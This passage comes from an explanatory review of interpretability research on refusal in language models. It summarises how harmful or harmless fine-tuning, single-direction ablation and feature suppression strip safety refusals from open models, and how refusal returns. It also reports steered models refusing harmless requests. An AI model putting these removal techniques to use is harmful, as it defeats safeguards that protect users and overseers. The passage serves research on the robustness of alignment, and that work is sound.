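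The test was also a little easy, because the researchers applied the probes to the same requests they had used to fit them. On new requests, the probes for Llama scored 0.824 to 0.942, compared with 0.813 for the words alone. Other work has found larger internal changes. *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026) reports that harmful fine-tuning of models that write code cut their probability of opening with a refusal from between 0.52 and 0.92 to between 0.03 and 0.07. The fine-tuning clearly altered more than the opening words, because it also turned the directions that represent harmfulness by 54° on average. Unrelated directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are almost always close to 90° apart, so the old and new directions still had a good deal in common.

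### Restoring refusal from an intact copy

Activation patching tests more directly whether a fine-tuned model can still refuse. Lee and colleagues ran the intact and fine-tuned versions of a model side by side on the same text. At one layer, they replaced all of the fine-tuned model's activations with the intact model's, both while it read the request and at every step of its reply. The later layers kept their fine-tuned weights and processed the substituted activations.

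Refusal returned abruptly as patching moved to later layers. In Llama, which has 32 layers, patching at layer 12 restored refusal on at most 5% of requests. Patching at layer 15 restored it on 77–91%, and from layer 18 the patched model refused almost as often as the intact model. Across the six models, the change came between about halfway and four-fifths of the way through the network.

Two controls help rule out simpler explanations. Patching a model with its own activations checked that the procedure itself had no effect. Patching in the intact model's activations for an unrelated harmless request restored almost no refusal. So restoring refusal depended on activations that the intact model had computed from a harmful request.

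The result rules out one strong form of erasure, because the upper layers of the fine-tuned model can still turn the right activations into a refusal, even though fine-tuning changed those layers too. But the activations come from a model that hasn't lost its refusals, and by the middle layers they may already contain the decision to refuse. If an experimenter could feed signals from a trained dog's brain into a dog that had stopped jumping, and the second dog jumped, we would know that the connection from its brain to its legs still worked, but not whether it had kept any memory of the shock. Patching leaves the same uncertainty about the lower layers of the fine-tuned model.

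The amount of the intact model's activity needed to restore refusal varies between models. In Llama, adding back only the largest single component of the difference between the intact and fine-tuned activations restored at most 35% of refusals, while the full patch restored at least 90%. In the larger OLMo model, one component restored nearly all refusals. Being able to remove refusal easily by deleting one direction therefore doesn't necessarily mean that everything about refusal lies along that direction.

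### When the lower layers cannot change

To test whether refusal depends on the layers up to the point where patching restores it, Lee and colleagues froze those layers and fine-tuned only the ones above. After training on 100 harmful examples, the models refused at most 4% of requests, so freezing the layers did not preserve refusal. Refusal also collapsed when the researchers instead froze the same number of layers at the other end of the network.

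Afterwards, the layer at which patching in intact activations restored refusal in Llama also moved, from layer 15 to layer 27 or 28. Layer 15 was therefore where one kind of fine-tuning disrupted refusal. It was not where the model stores refusal, or at least not the only place where fine-tuning can disrupt it. The same caution applies to silencing a brain region in an animal, since a disturbance elsewhere might also have stopped the avoidance.

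Freezing layers helped when the training data contained fewer harmful examples. With five, Llama with frozen layers still refused 91–96% of requests, compared with at most 5% without freezing. By 25 examples, the protection had collapsed. A provider could use freezing to protect against a few harmful examples that get into a customer's data by accident, but the researchers don't recommend relying on it against anyone who can choose how many to include.

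Comparing the two ways of scoring replies gave the most interesting result for the study of caution. With the lower layers frozen, explicit refusal had almost gone, but Llama-Guard rated fewer replies as unsafe. Of 1,800 replies, 535 (30%) matched no refusal pattern but were rated safe, compared with 7% after fine-tuning the whole model. Two-thirds of these replies contained a legal or ethical warning. When asked for help teaching people to bully others online, Llama replied that "it's best to be respectful and kind when interacting with others online".

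These 535 replies had a median length of 55 words, and only one failed a check for broken or repetitive text. Their share of replies ranged from 9% for Llama to 54% for the larger OLMo model. One kind of fine-tuning often replaced an open refusal with a lecture, so counting only explicit refusals would wrongly suggest that both kinds removed the same thing.

This is evidence that cautious behavior can remain after the stock refusal is gone. It isn't evidence of overcaution, since the requests were harmful and a warning was a reasonable response. It also doesn't show that the warnings came from safety training. People often condemn bullying and theft in ordinary text, so a base model that had never learned to refuse might sometimes write the same thing.

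A small part of the change to the weights also caused most of the loss of refusal. In four models, after short fine-tuning runs, the researchers removed the two largest components of the change in each block of weights. Refusal returned to between 76% and 100%, whereas removing two random components never raised it above 26%. But this repair partly restores the original weights, so it doesn't establish whether the fine-tuned model had kept its refusal training. Llama also became harder to repair as the harmful fine-tuning went on, and after the longest runs the same repair brought back only about a third of refusals.

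### When harmless training removes refusal

Fine-tuning on harmful examples directly teaches a model to comply with harmful requests, so it isn't surprising that it removes refusal. Fine-tuning on harmless examples is a better test of whether other training easily displaces refusal. Guo, Chen and colleagues (*When Safety Routing Breaks*, 2026) fine-tuned safety-trained models on 100 harmless examples. Rates of harmful answers rose from nearly zero to as high as 85.7%, while accuracy on science questions fell by only about 10%.

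The researchers then examined what happened to the tendency to refuse as a request passed through the layers. They used a technique called the logit lens, which applies a model's final step to its intermediate activations and so estimates which token the model would produce if it stopped at that layer. If $z_\ell(t)$ is the resulting score for token $t$ at layer $\ell$, their measure was

$$m_\ell = \max_{t \in R} z_\ell(t) - \max_{t \in C} z_\ell(t)$$

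where $R$ is a set of tokens that begin refusals and $C$ a set that begin compliant answers. In the safety-trained model, $m_\ell$ became positive in the last layers, meaning that refusal had won. After harmless fine-tuning, the refusal score still rose through the middle and late layers. But the compliance score rose earlier and went higher, so $m_\ell$ stayed negative.

This is better evidence of suppression than the probes provide, because it concerns the tendency to refuse and not just the ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. The refusal score still rises, but something else outweighs it. The argument has a gap, though, because Guo and colleagues compared the same model only before and after the harmless fine-tuning. A base model's refusal score might also rise somewhat when it reads a harmful request, and we would need to subtract that rise to know how much safety training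 contributed.

They propose that safety training builds a narrow route from representations of harm to refusal, and that fine-tuning disrupts the end of that route. Their evidence is a measure of sharpness, roughly how much a small change to a block of weights can affect the model's probability of giving a particular answer. In the last layer, harmless fine-tuning increased the sharpness for refusals by a factor of 11.2, compared with 1.2 for science answers. This evidence may be partly circular. The measure depends on the gradient of the log-probability of a refusal, which tends to be tiny when the model is almost certain to refuse and larger when it isn't. So some of the increase could result from losing refusal, whatever the cause.

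In Guo and colleagues' patching experiment, the switch from refusal to compliance appeared to happen mainly in the final layer, whereas Lee and colleagues found it much earlier. Both could be right, because one experiment used harmless training and measured only the preference for the first token, while the other used harmful training and measured whole replies. There may also be no single correct location, since freezing can move the damage from one part of a model to another.

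### How quickly refusal comes back

Psychologists sometimes measure hidden memory by how much less training it takes to learn something a second time. If learning takes $N_1$ trials at first and $N_2$ trials after the subject seems to have forgotten, the saving is

$$\frac{N_1 - N_2}{N_1}$$

A large saving in retraining suggests that some of the original learning survived. For refusals, $N_2$, the number of examples needed to restore the behavior, is very small. In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) reduced Llama-2-7B-Chat's score on a safety test from 100% to 0% with ten examples. Training on ten refusals then brought it back to about 99%.

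Training on a single refusal may be enough to restore refusal after harmful fine-tuning. In *Safety at One Shot*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned several models on 100 harmful examples and then trained them on one carefully selected refusal. Llama-3.1-8B's rate of harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 95.5% after the harmful training and fell to zero after the refusal training. Qwen2.5-7B's rate rose from 12.1% to 98.8% and then fell to 10%. An older Llama model took about as long to recover after 1,000 harmful examples as after ten.

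Zhang and colleagues attribute this to different refusals pushing the weights in similar directions. For Llama-3.1-8B, the weight change called for by one refusal overlapped by more than 80% with the average change for a whole set. This explains how one example can affect refusals of many kinds of request. The explanation doesn't depend on the model having already learned to refuse.

The main problem with treating quick recovery as a sign of hidden memory is the lack of a baseline. These experiments measure how much training a model needs to relearn refusal ($N_2$), but calculating a saving also requires knowing how much it needed to learn refusal the first time ($N_1$). The original safety training is a poor guide to $N_1$ because its developers were trying to teach much more than a stock refusal. A fair comparison would give the same one or ten refusals to a base model without safety training.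 If the base model learned to refuse just as quickly, there would be no saving. This is a real possibility, since base models become much safer as soon as their replies start with an apology.

Some of Zhang and colleagues' results also look more like new learning than recovery. Mistral-7B gave harmful answers to 23.6% of requests before this training, but only 16.4% after training on the harmful examples and the single refusal. Recovering its original tendency to refuse should at best have brought the rate back to 23.6%, so the new refusal must have added to that tendency.

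When an animal's extinguished response returns after a rest or a change of cage, that is stronger evidence that the original learning survived, because nobody has retrained the animal. In a seemingly similar result, Guo and colleagues halved a fine-tuned model's rate of harmful answers by supplying a fixed refusal-like opening, without changing the model's weights. But this also works on base models, so it can't show that earlier refusal training survived.

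Zheng and colleagues ran a well-controlled test of hidden memory, though for facts and not for refusals. They trained a small model from scratch on invented biographies of 100,000 people and then taught it to answer questions about them. When they started training it on new people, its accuracy on the old questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10% within 150 updates. They then retrained it on half of the old questions and tested it on the other half. Accuracy returned to almost 100%, and it still reached 96% when they did the retraining after training on the new people had finished. The retraining didn't include the answers to the test questions, so the model must have kept them.

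Zheng and colleagues infer that much apparent forgetting is spurious, and they include the loss of safety as an example. But their experiment separates the facts the model learned from its habit of using them to answer a certain kind of question. The model kept the facts, and the researchers conclude that the first 150 updates undid the habit. Refusal seems closer to the habit. If so, a fine-tuned model still knows which requests are harmful, as the probes suggest, but may really have lost some of its tendency to act on that knowledge.

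### The older tendencies underneath

The evidence that a model's earlier tendencies survive refusal training in suppressed form is stronger than the evidence that refusal survives later fine-tuning.

Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, studied GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model that often continues rude text with more rudeness. They found particular sets of weights that made toxic words more likely. They then trained the model on pairs of continuations in which the non-toxic one was preferred, and its average toxicity score fell from 0.453 to 0.208. The training barely changed the toxic sets of weights. Small changes across the rest of the model made them less active, and the researchers were able to restore the toxic output. They concluded that preference training had bypassed the model's tendency to produce toxic text without removing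 it.

GPT-2 is a small model, and toxicity is different from refusal. *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (2024), which examined four models, also calls the explanation incomplete because it assumes that toxicity depends on a small number of units. That criticism is about how the suppression works, so the older tendency may still remain.

A language model first learns to continue whatever text it is given. If safety training works as it did in GPT-2, the model learns refusal later, and refusal suppresses the earlier habit without erasing it, much as extinction seems to suppress an animal's fear. Removing refusal by fine-tuning would then be more like the return of an extinguished fear than like extinction.

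Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, go further and argue that models are pulled back towards their pretraining. They treat a model as a compressed version of all the text it has learned from. When new training disturbs the model, it loses more of its fit to small datasets than to large ones, in roughly this proportion:

$$|D_1| \, \Delta_1 \approx |D_2| \, \Delta_2$$

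Here $|D_1|$ and $|D_2|$ are the sizes of the pretraining and safety datasets, and $\Delta_1$ and $\Delta_2$ are the changes in the model's fit to each. If the pretraining dataset were 10,000 times larger than the safety dataset, the same disturbance would damage the fit to the safety data 10,000 times as much as the fit to the pretraining data. The researchers compare this to two springs joined end to end, where the weaker one stretches further. Their derivation greatly simplifies how models store text, so the proportion is better read as a tendency than as a prediction.

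Ji and colleagues tested the idea by training two small models on between 1,000 and 10,000 examples of safe replies and then on up to 2,000 unsafe ones. Models trained on more safe replies started out safer but lost their safety faster, and they could end up less safe than those trained on fewer. The decline then slowed, which Ji and colleagues interpret as the model approaching its pretrained state. The initial drop was also faster in larger models and in models with more pretraining.

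These results fit a pull towards pretraining, but other explanations fit too. A model that starts out safer has more safety to lose. The unsafe examples also taught unsafe behavior directly, so the models may have been learning new behavior rather than reverting, and learning usually slows after a fast start. In a separate test, the researchers trained models forwards and backwards between successive stages of fine-tuning and found that going back was always easier. Some of the differences were tiny, though, such as a training loss of 0.1719 going back and 0.1721 going forward.

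Harmless fine-tuning may not cleanly test whether a pull towards pretraining weakens refusal, even though the data contains no unsafe answers. In most ordinary instruction data, every request gets a helpful answer, which may teach a model to begin its replies by complying. That would weaken refusal without any pull from pretraining. Researchers also disagree about which examples matter. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) links the return to pretraining with examples that differ most from what the safety-trained model would have predicted. Guo and colleagues sorted harmless examples in a related way and found that high-conflict, low-conflict and random selections all weakened safety about equally. A general pull towards pretraining also doesn't easily explain why the model in *Spectral Unforgetting* refused more after ordinary fine-tuning.

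If Ji and colleagues are right, more safety training makes refusal collapse faster, at least at first. Animals seem to show the opposite. Rats were harder to treat after more avoidance training, and dogs that had practiced jumping more were harder to stop from jumping. The comparison is loose because the animals were either free to keep practicing their response or only prevented from making it, while the models were trained on examples of the opposite behavior.

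## What does removing one activation direction show?

Fine-tuning removes refusal by changing a model's weights. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) eliminated most explicit refusals in chat models without training, by removing a single direction from the models' activations. This makes refusal seem like a superficial addition to a model that would otherwise comply. Whether the result supports that interpretation depends on what removing the direction does to the activations.

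### The geometry of ablation

Let $\mu_H$ be the average of a model's activations for a set of harmful requests that it refuses, and $\mu_S$ the average for harmless requests that it answers. The refusal direction is the direction from the second average to the first:

$$r = \frac{\mu_H - \mu_S}{\lVert \mu_H - \mu_S \rVert}$$

Dividing by the distance between the averages gives $r$ a length of one. The product $r \cdot x$ then measures how far any activation $x$ extends along this direction, and direction ablation subtracts exactly that much:

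$$x' = x - r(r \cdot x)$$

Suppose, in a two-dimensional example with invented numbers, that the harmful average is (5, 5) and the harmless average is (2, 1). The difference is (3, 4), and dividing it by its length, 5, gives $r$ = (0.6, 0.8). The harmful average has a component along $r$ of 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 5 = 7. Subtracting 7 times $r$, or (4.2, 5.6), leaves (0.8, −0.6). The harmless average has a component of 2, and subtracting 2 times $r$, or (1.2, 1.6), also leaves (0.8, −0.6), so the two averages become identical.

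Individual requests can still differ after ablation. An unusual request at (8, 4) has a component of 8 along the removed direction, and ablation moves it to (3.2, −2.4). Ablation flattens the plane onto a line and preserves the differences between requests along that line. A real model has thousands of dimensions left after losing one, so most of the information in its activations survives.

The opposite operation is addition. Adding the full difference, (3, 4), to the harmless average moves it from (2, 1) to (5, 5), where the harmful average was. If the direction controls refusal, ablation should make the model answer harmful requests, and addition should make it refuse harmless ones.

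### Thirteen models and two measurements

Arditi and colleagues tested both predictions on 13 open chat models from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3 families, ranging from 1.8 billion to 72 billion parameters. Some developers had taught refusal mainly through demonstrations and others through preference comparisons. The researchers computed a separate direction for each model and ablated it throughout the network, so that no later layer could bring it back.

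The unaltered models refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests, and ablating the direction sharply reduced refusals in every model. On 100 harmless requests, adding the direction made the models refuse. One Gemma model declined to list the health benefits of yoga, saying that yoga could be dangerous. So a model can be made to refuse a harmless request, and give a reason, without any change to the request.

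The researchers measured refusal by searching each reply for phrases such as "I'm sorry" or "As an AI". This catches stock refusals but can misclassify replies in both directions. One Qwen reply contained a refusal phrase and then gave harmful information anyway, so the search counted it as a refusal. When asked for proof that the Earth is flat, an ablated Llama model explained that it is round. The search counted this as a non-refusal, though the reply was harmless.

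Because of these problems, the researchers also had the Llama Guard 2 classifier rate each reply. For Llama-3 8B, ablation cut the share of replies with a refusal phrase from 95% to 1%, but the share rated safe fell only from 97% to 15%, so at least 14% of the replies after ablation were rated safe without containing a refusal phrase. Some of these may reflect forms of caution that ablation leaves in place. Others may be broken text. Prakash, Yeo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond I’m Sorry, I Can’t* that Llama Guard 2 can also rate broken text as safe.

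Ablation did more than stop the model from producing certain words. When asked to say "I cannot provide instructions" for something dangerous, the ablated Llama-3 8B repeated the sentence without difficulty. When given five requests and asked which it should accept and which it should reject, it sorted them just as the unaltered model had, though some of its reasons made no sense. This was one question to one model, but it suggests that ablation can change what a model refuses without changing what it says it should refuse.

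### More than one direction

Describing refusal as "a single direction" turned out to be an overstatement. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) searched directly for directions with two properties. Adding more of the direction had to make refusal steadily more likely, and ablating it had to make the model answer harmful requests without changing its answers to harmless ones.

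They found whole regions of such directions. Each region is a cone built from perpendicular directions $b_1, \dots, b_k$, and contains every mixture of them with no negative amounts:

$$\lambda_1 b_1 + \lambda_2 b_2 + \dots + \lambda_k b_k, \qquad \lambda_i \ge 0$$

To test a cone, the researchers drew 256 directions from it at random and ablated each one separately. They found cones of up to five dimensions in all the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models they tested. As the number of dimensions grew, more of the sampled directions had little effect, though larger Qwen models could support more dimensions than smaller ones.

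A cone doesn't by itself show that a model has several mechanisms for refusing. Two perpendicular directions might both affect the same mechanism, because later layers mix them. Wollschläger and colleagues observed this mixing. When they ablated one of two perpendicular refusal directions, the model's activations also aligned less with the other in later layers.

They therefore proposed a stricter test, representational independence. Let $x_\ell$ be the normal activations at layer $\ell$, and $x_\ell^{-v}$ the activations at that layer when the experimenter ablates direction $v$. Directions $u$ and $v$ are independent if, at every layer,

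$$\cos(x_\ell, u) = \cos(x_\ell^{-v}, u) \quad \text{and} \quad \cos(x_\ell, v) = \cos(x_\ell^{-u}, v)$$

Two directions, $u$ and $v$, are independent if ablating either one does not change how closely the model's activations align with the other, as measured by the cosine. Several directions came close to meeting this condition, and ablating any one of them reduced refusals much more than ablating a random direction did. In Gemma 2 2B, ablating more of them together removed more refusals, whereas combining several directions of the original kind, taken from different layers, did not help in the same way. This is fairly good evidence that the independent directions affect different parts of the refusal process.

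Removing one direction could be enough to stop a refusal even if several control it, because their contributions may add up and the model may refuse only when the total is high enough. Suppose two directions contribute 4 each, and refusal requires a total of 6. Removing either leaves 4, which is too little. Some requests might produce larger contributions, say 7 from each, and the model would still refuse those until it had lost both. This would explain why a single ablation has a large effect and a combined one has a larger effect. Arditi and colleagues' result would then show that each model needs its main refusal direction, but it wouldn't rule out contributions from others.

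However, the search looks for directions that change behavior when someone interferes with them, and a model might not normally use all of these. Wollschläger and colleagues partly addressed this by showing that certain text added to a request could also reduce activity along one of their independent directions. The model then complied in 36% of cases, similar to the effect of ablating the direction. But they optimized all their directions towards the same target replies, which they acknowledge may have limited how distinct the mechanisms could be.

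The original direction also captures more than refusal. Ablating it lowered Gemma 2 9B's score on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, from 61.1 to 52.8. Ablating the direction that Wollschläger and colleagues found by search lowered the score only to 56.7. Some of the drop therefore seems to come from removing other differences between the average harmful and harmless request rather than from the loss of refusal.

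Different kinds of refusal may also use somewhat different directions. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) found distinct directions for 11 categories of refusal, although they shared a large component. *Refusal Is Complicated As Hell* reports that models with about 9 billion parameters have two nearly perpendicular directions for two types of harm. It cautions that geometrically distinct directions may not have distinct causes, the problem that representational independence is meant to address.

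Another challenge to the single direction is less convincing. Hildebrandt, Maier and colleagues (*Refusal Behavior in Large Language Models*, 2025) compressed the activations of six small models into a few dimensions and measured how well harmful and harmless requests separated. On a scale where 0 means complete overlap and −1 very strong separation, the best result for one Qwen model was −0.44 with a linear method and −0.89 with a nonlinear one. They conclude that refusal is nonlinear. But they didn't alter the activations to see whether refusal changed, and the separation they measured may reflect how the models represent harm more than what makes them refuse.

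### Judging harm and declining to help

The same ambiguity affects Arditi and colleagues' direction. They compared harmful requests that models refused with harmless requests that models answered, so harmfulness and refusal always went together. They acknowledge that what they call the refusal direction might represent harm or danger instead.

In one experiment, the researchers ran four base models on harmful and harmless requests and compared the activations with the refusal direction from the corresponding chat model. Harmful requests aligned with it much more closely than harmless ones, even though base models don't refuse. The researchers concluded that refusal training had repurposed something already in the model.

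*Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (2026) reports a somewhat different result for one small model, OLMo-2 1B. A direction that could control refusal first appeared when the developers trained the model on demonstrations. It differed from the base model's direction and changed little in later stages of training. The two results are compatible, because a base model might separate harmful from harmless requests along the chat model's direction but separate them more strongly along another.

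Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, tried to separate harmfulness from refusal by studying harmful requests that a model answered and harmless ones that it refused. They read the activations at the last token of the user's request and at the last token of the whole prompt, which includes markers after the request.

At the end of the request, the activations grouped mainly by harmfulness. Harmful requests that the model went on to answer looked like other harmful requests, and harmless requests that it went on to refuse looked like other harmless ones. At the end of the prompt, the activations instead grouped by whether the model would refuse. Over-refusal may therefore sometimes occur even when the model has internally classed the request as harmless. Such refusals would be a little like the behavior of the dogs that kept jumping after their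 visible signs of fear had gone.

This grouping does not prove that the model represents harm and refusal separately, because the model could, for example, have changed its assessment of harm between the two points. So Zhao and colleagues extracted a harmfulness direction at the first point and a refusal direction at the second, and designed a test in which the two should have opposite effects. They told the model that a user wanted to make a cake, and asked it to answer "Certainly" if this could cause harm and "No" if it could not.

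The model normally answered "No". Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", as if the cake were dangerous, but adding the refusal direction left it at "No". If the refusal direction represented harm, adding it should also have pushed the answer towards "Certainly". With a dangerous request, subtracting the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "Certainly" to "No", and so did adding the refusal direction.

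The refusal direction seems to push the model towards "No" whatever the question, and "No" is also the correct answer about the cake. So the cake test can't show that the model's judgment stayed intact, because the push could have hidden a change. The test does show that the two directions work differently, but not whether the refusal direction represents a decision to decline or only a tendency to produce words people use when declining.

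The two directions are also nearly perpendicular in Llama 2, with a cosine of about 0.1. *HARC* (2026) found a similar separation in five model families. In Llama-3.1-8B, the directions diverged most in the late layers.

A harmfulness direction taken from the last token of a request could partly reflect punctuation. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026), which examined a similar direction, 84% of the harmful requests ended in a word rather than a punctuation mark, compared with 19% of the harmless ones. The same problem could affect the grouping that Zhao and colleagues found at the end of requests. Punctuation is a less plausible explanation of the cake result, because making a request seem to lack a full stop shouldn't make a model call baking harmful.

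The separation between harmfulness and refusal helps explain why a model can stop refusing harmful requests but still recognize them as harmful. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* found that fine-tuning models to accept harmful requests had little effect on their internal representation of harmfulness, which fits the probe results from fine-tuned models. Zhao and colleagues also found that refusal directions were more consistent across types of harm than harmfulness directions. They suggest this may be why training a model to accept one kind of harmful request can weaken its refusal of others.

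### Features that stay silent until others are suppressed

A component can also matter for refusal without being active. Prakash and colleagues studied Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B using sparse autoencoders. These are separate networks that re-express a model's activations as a large set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. For each of 861 harmful requests, they looked for a set of features whose suppression would turn refusal into compliance. They found such a set for about 70% of the requests in Llama and 33% in Gemma.

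In these sets, 77 of the 110 features in Llama and 1,656 of the 2,538 in Gemma were inactive on the requests for which they seemed to matter. Suppressing an inactive feature should do nothing, so the researchers tested whether the search had included these by mistake. When they suppressed only the other features, compliance fell to 372 of the 861 requests in Llama (43%) and 103 in Gemma (12%).

They propose that suppressing the active features causes some silent ones to switch on and keep refusal going. Researchers call this the hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads when it lost one. Prakash and colleagues found direct support for this explanation when they suppressed the active features and 74% of the silent ones they were watching in Llama became active. As a control, suppressing an equal number of randomly chosen active features produced no compliance in Llama and only five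 cases in Gemma.

The Llama result may not show a backup defense. About 97% of the features that switched on did so at the marker that opens every text. Llama processes text from left to right, so its activations at that marker can't depend on the request that follows. These features must have been responding to the suppression, not the harmful content. They might still affect refusal, because Llama can use its activations at the marker when it processes later text, but they could also be a side effect of disturbing the network.

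The evidence from Gemma is better. Its features switched on at a wider range of positions, with only 16% of their activity at the opening marker. When the researchers artificially increased that activity during harmless requests, Gemma described meditation as potentially harmful, and at higher levels it refused to discuss the subject. Llama produced garbled text containing the word "no". This test is more informative than the exact feature counts, since two sparse autoencoders trained from different starting points may share only about 30% of their features.

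Dormant features make ablation results harder to interpret. If a model still refuses after a component is removed, that component may have produced the refusals before the ablation, with another component producing them afterward. A component that appears inactive in an intact model may also be part of what the model learned.

### A control point does not measure strength

Ablation shows that most explicit refusals in these models depend on a small part of the activation space, even if there is more than one way to disrupt it. It reveals little about how strongly the models learned to refuse, because it sets the component along $r$ to zero whether that component was small or large.

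Suppose two models refuse whenever this component exceeds 3. A harmful request produces a component of 4 in one model and 40 in the other. Ablation sets both components to zero, so both models comply, even though the second was much further above the threshold. Subtracting a fixed amount, such as 2, would reveal this difference, because only the first model would comply.

Even this would measure only how far the activations are from a threshold, not how much training it would take to move them below it, which depends on how the weights respond to new examples. Ablation while a model runs doesn't change the weights, so the model refuses exactly as before once the ablation stops, much as an animal might resume avoiding when a temporarily inactivated brain region recovers. We therefore can't infer from ablation whether refusal would fade under further training. The fine-tuning experiments address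 that more directly, and interpreting them doesn't require having found a refusal direction.

Other well-learned properties may also have narrow control points. Arditi and colleagues cite studies that found directions for sentiment, truth and the language of a text, and used such directions to steer what models wrote. Models are good at telling French from English, even though the language of a text has such a direction. To show that narrowness is a sign of weak learning, researchers would need to ablate directions for several behaviors and find that the behaviors easiest to remove this way are also the easiest to erase with further training.

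One study suggests that training designed to strengthen refusal could even make it easier to remove in some cases. In latent adversarial training, developers disturb a model's activations during training so that it learns to refuse despite the disturbance. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal* (2025) reports that this concentrated refusal into fewer directions, although the researchers had expected it to spread refusal over more. The resulting models held up slightly better when researchers ablated directions taken from other models, but worse when they ablated the models' own directions.

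### The case that narrow means shallow

Arditi and colleagues take their result as evidence that current safety training is brittle, and there is a good argument for the stronger claim that the learning is shallow. If a model had thoroughly learned not to help with harm, we might expect many of its other tendencies to support refusal. It might recognize a dangerous plan, foresee that someone would be hurt, or notice a conflict with its instructions, any of which could lead it to decline. Removing one component should then leave others that can still produce a refusal.

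The ablated Llama-3 8B could still identify which requests it should reject, but it complied with most harmful requests anyway. On this view, refusal depends on a narrow channel because refusal training did little more than connect an existing representation of harmful requests to a stock way of declining. Zhao and colleagues' evidence that the refusal direction mostly carries a superficial signal fits this view well.

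*Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* strengthens the argument by tracing the narrowness of refusal in OLMo-2 1B to training data in which refusals begin in much the same way. Training with more varied openings spread refusal over more directions and made ablation less effective. This fits the earlier finding that safety training mainly affects the first few tokens of a reply. A model that has learned only one way to begin a refusal may need only one internal signal to trigger it.

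This is strong evidence that refusal is poorly connected to the rest of what the model knows, though the independent directions and dormant features suggest that it understates how much training built. It is weaker evidence that refusal would be easy to train away. The same result on varied openings can support the opposite conclusion, because if changing only the wording of refusals makes them harder to ablate, ease of ablation partly reflects how repetitive the wording was. A model might learn one stock refusal from a million examples and produce it almost every time, yet that refusal could still be easy to ablate.

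An experiment could test whether refusal that is easy to ablate is also weakly learned. Researchers could train two sets of models until they refuse equally often, one with refusal concentrated in a single direction and the other with refusal spread over many, and then give both the same further training on harmless data. If the concentrated refusals disappeared sooner, that would be evidence that they were more weakly learned. If both lasted equally long, ease of ablation would show where refusal can be interrupted but not how well it would persist.

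## Which kinds of overcaution survive when refusal is removed?

Most experiments on removing refusal count how often a model openly declines a harmful request. By that measure refusal is shallow, since a short fine-tuning run or a single ablation removes most of it from open models. But an overcautious model can also refuse harmless requests, claim that it can't do something or needs more information, or add too many warnings to its answer. Removing explicit refusals could leave any of these behaviors in place, along with the ability to recognize sensitive requests, which they depend on.

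### Eleven kinds of refusal

Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, compared refusals that models give for different reasons, using 11 kinds of request. Six concern safety or content policy, such as hate speech, help with crimes, and professional advice that a model isn't qualified to give. Two concern ability, because the user asks for something a text model can't produce or treats the model as a person with a body and a past. Two are too incomplete or indeterminate to answer. The paper labels the remaining kind over-refusal, though the label is misleading.

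For each kind of request, the researchers computed a refusal direction from 32 requests of that kind and 32 harmless ones, in three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. In Gemma, different samples of the same kind of request gave almost identical directions, with cosines of about 0.96 or more. Different kinds often gave quite different directions. The cosine between the directions for hate speech and crime was 0.92, but between those for hate speech and incomplete requests it was only 0.42. The directions fell into two groups, one for safety and content policy and one for inability and missing information.

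Adding almost any of these directions to a model's activations made the model refuse nearly everything. The researchers tested this on 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests, chosen so that the unaltered model refused half of each type. Each of the 11 directions made Gemma refuse at least 92% of each type.

The choice of direction mainly changed the reason the model gave for not complying. In one example, a model was asked how to steal money from an old lady. When it was pushed along the direction for requests that treat it as a person, it replied that it was an AI and couldn't steal. When it was pushed along the direction for incomplete requests, it replied that it didn't understand.

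Joad and colleagues conclude that the directions work as a single control. Some of the similarity comes from testing near the maximum refusal rate, where the directions can't differ much. But weaker pushes also tended to raise both kinds of refusal together, which supports the conclusion. The one clear exception was the direction for incomplete requests, which left Qwen refusing about half of each type, as it had before.

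Even if all refusals shared a control, they could still have different causes, and removing one cause wouldn't prevent refusals that have another. Ablation is the better test of whether different refusals depend on the same thing.

### What one ablation left behind

The researchers next ablated one direction derived from safety refusals and tested each kind of request separately, using 47 requests that Gemma had originally refused. The table covers eight of the 11 kinds and shows how many of these requests each model refused after the ablation.

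| Kind of request | Gemma | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 0% | 2% | 11% |
| Help with crimes | 0% | 11% | 4% |
| Unqualified professional advice | 6% | 4% | 2% |
| Other safety concerns | 15% | 43% | 17% |
| Treats the model as a person | 45% | 40% | 47% |
| Beyond the model's abilities | 45% | 38% | 28% |
| Indeterminate | 45% | 49% | 28% |
| Incomplete | 34% | 11% | 15% |

The paper summarizes the last four rows as residual refusal of roughly 0.3 to 0.5. That describes Gemma well, but Llama and Qwen rarely refused incomplete requests after the ablation, and Llama still refused many requests in one of the safety categories. Only the Gemma column is a before-and-after comparison. The other two models were given requests that Gemma had refused, and they may have answered some of those even before the ablation.

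Refusals to give professional advice almost disappeared after refusal was removed. In these models, "I am not a lawyer" behaves like a safety refusal, even though it is worded as a claim about ability.

Ablating directions drawn evenly from all 11 kinds of request removed 35% to 46% of refusals on average. In Qwen, the figure ranged from 17% to 64% depending on which requests the researchers drew. The paper also reports higher figures for a direction drawn from all 11 kinds: 69.5% in Llama, 81.1% in Gemma and 87.1% in Qwen. These would suggest that the different kinds of refusal have a lot in common, but the appendices show that they match the best result for each model across several ways of choosing the requests, and Qwen's came from a single safety dataset.

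How much refusal survives an ablation therefore depends heavily on the exact direction, so Gemma's 45% does not measure how deeply the model learned those refusals. Refusals based on inability or missing information also held up better against the more effective directions, which is better evidence that they are partly separate from other refusals. The direction behind Gemma's 81.1% removed 97% of safety and content-policy refusals, but only 41% of those based on inability or missing information. For Qwen, the figures were 92% and 76%.

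### Can't or won't?

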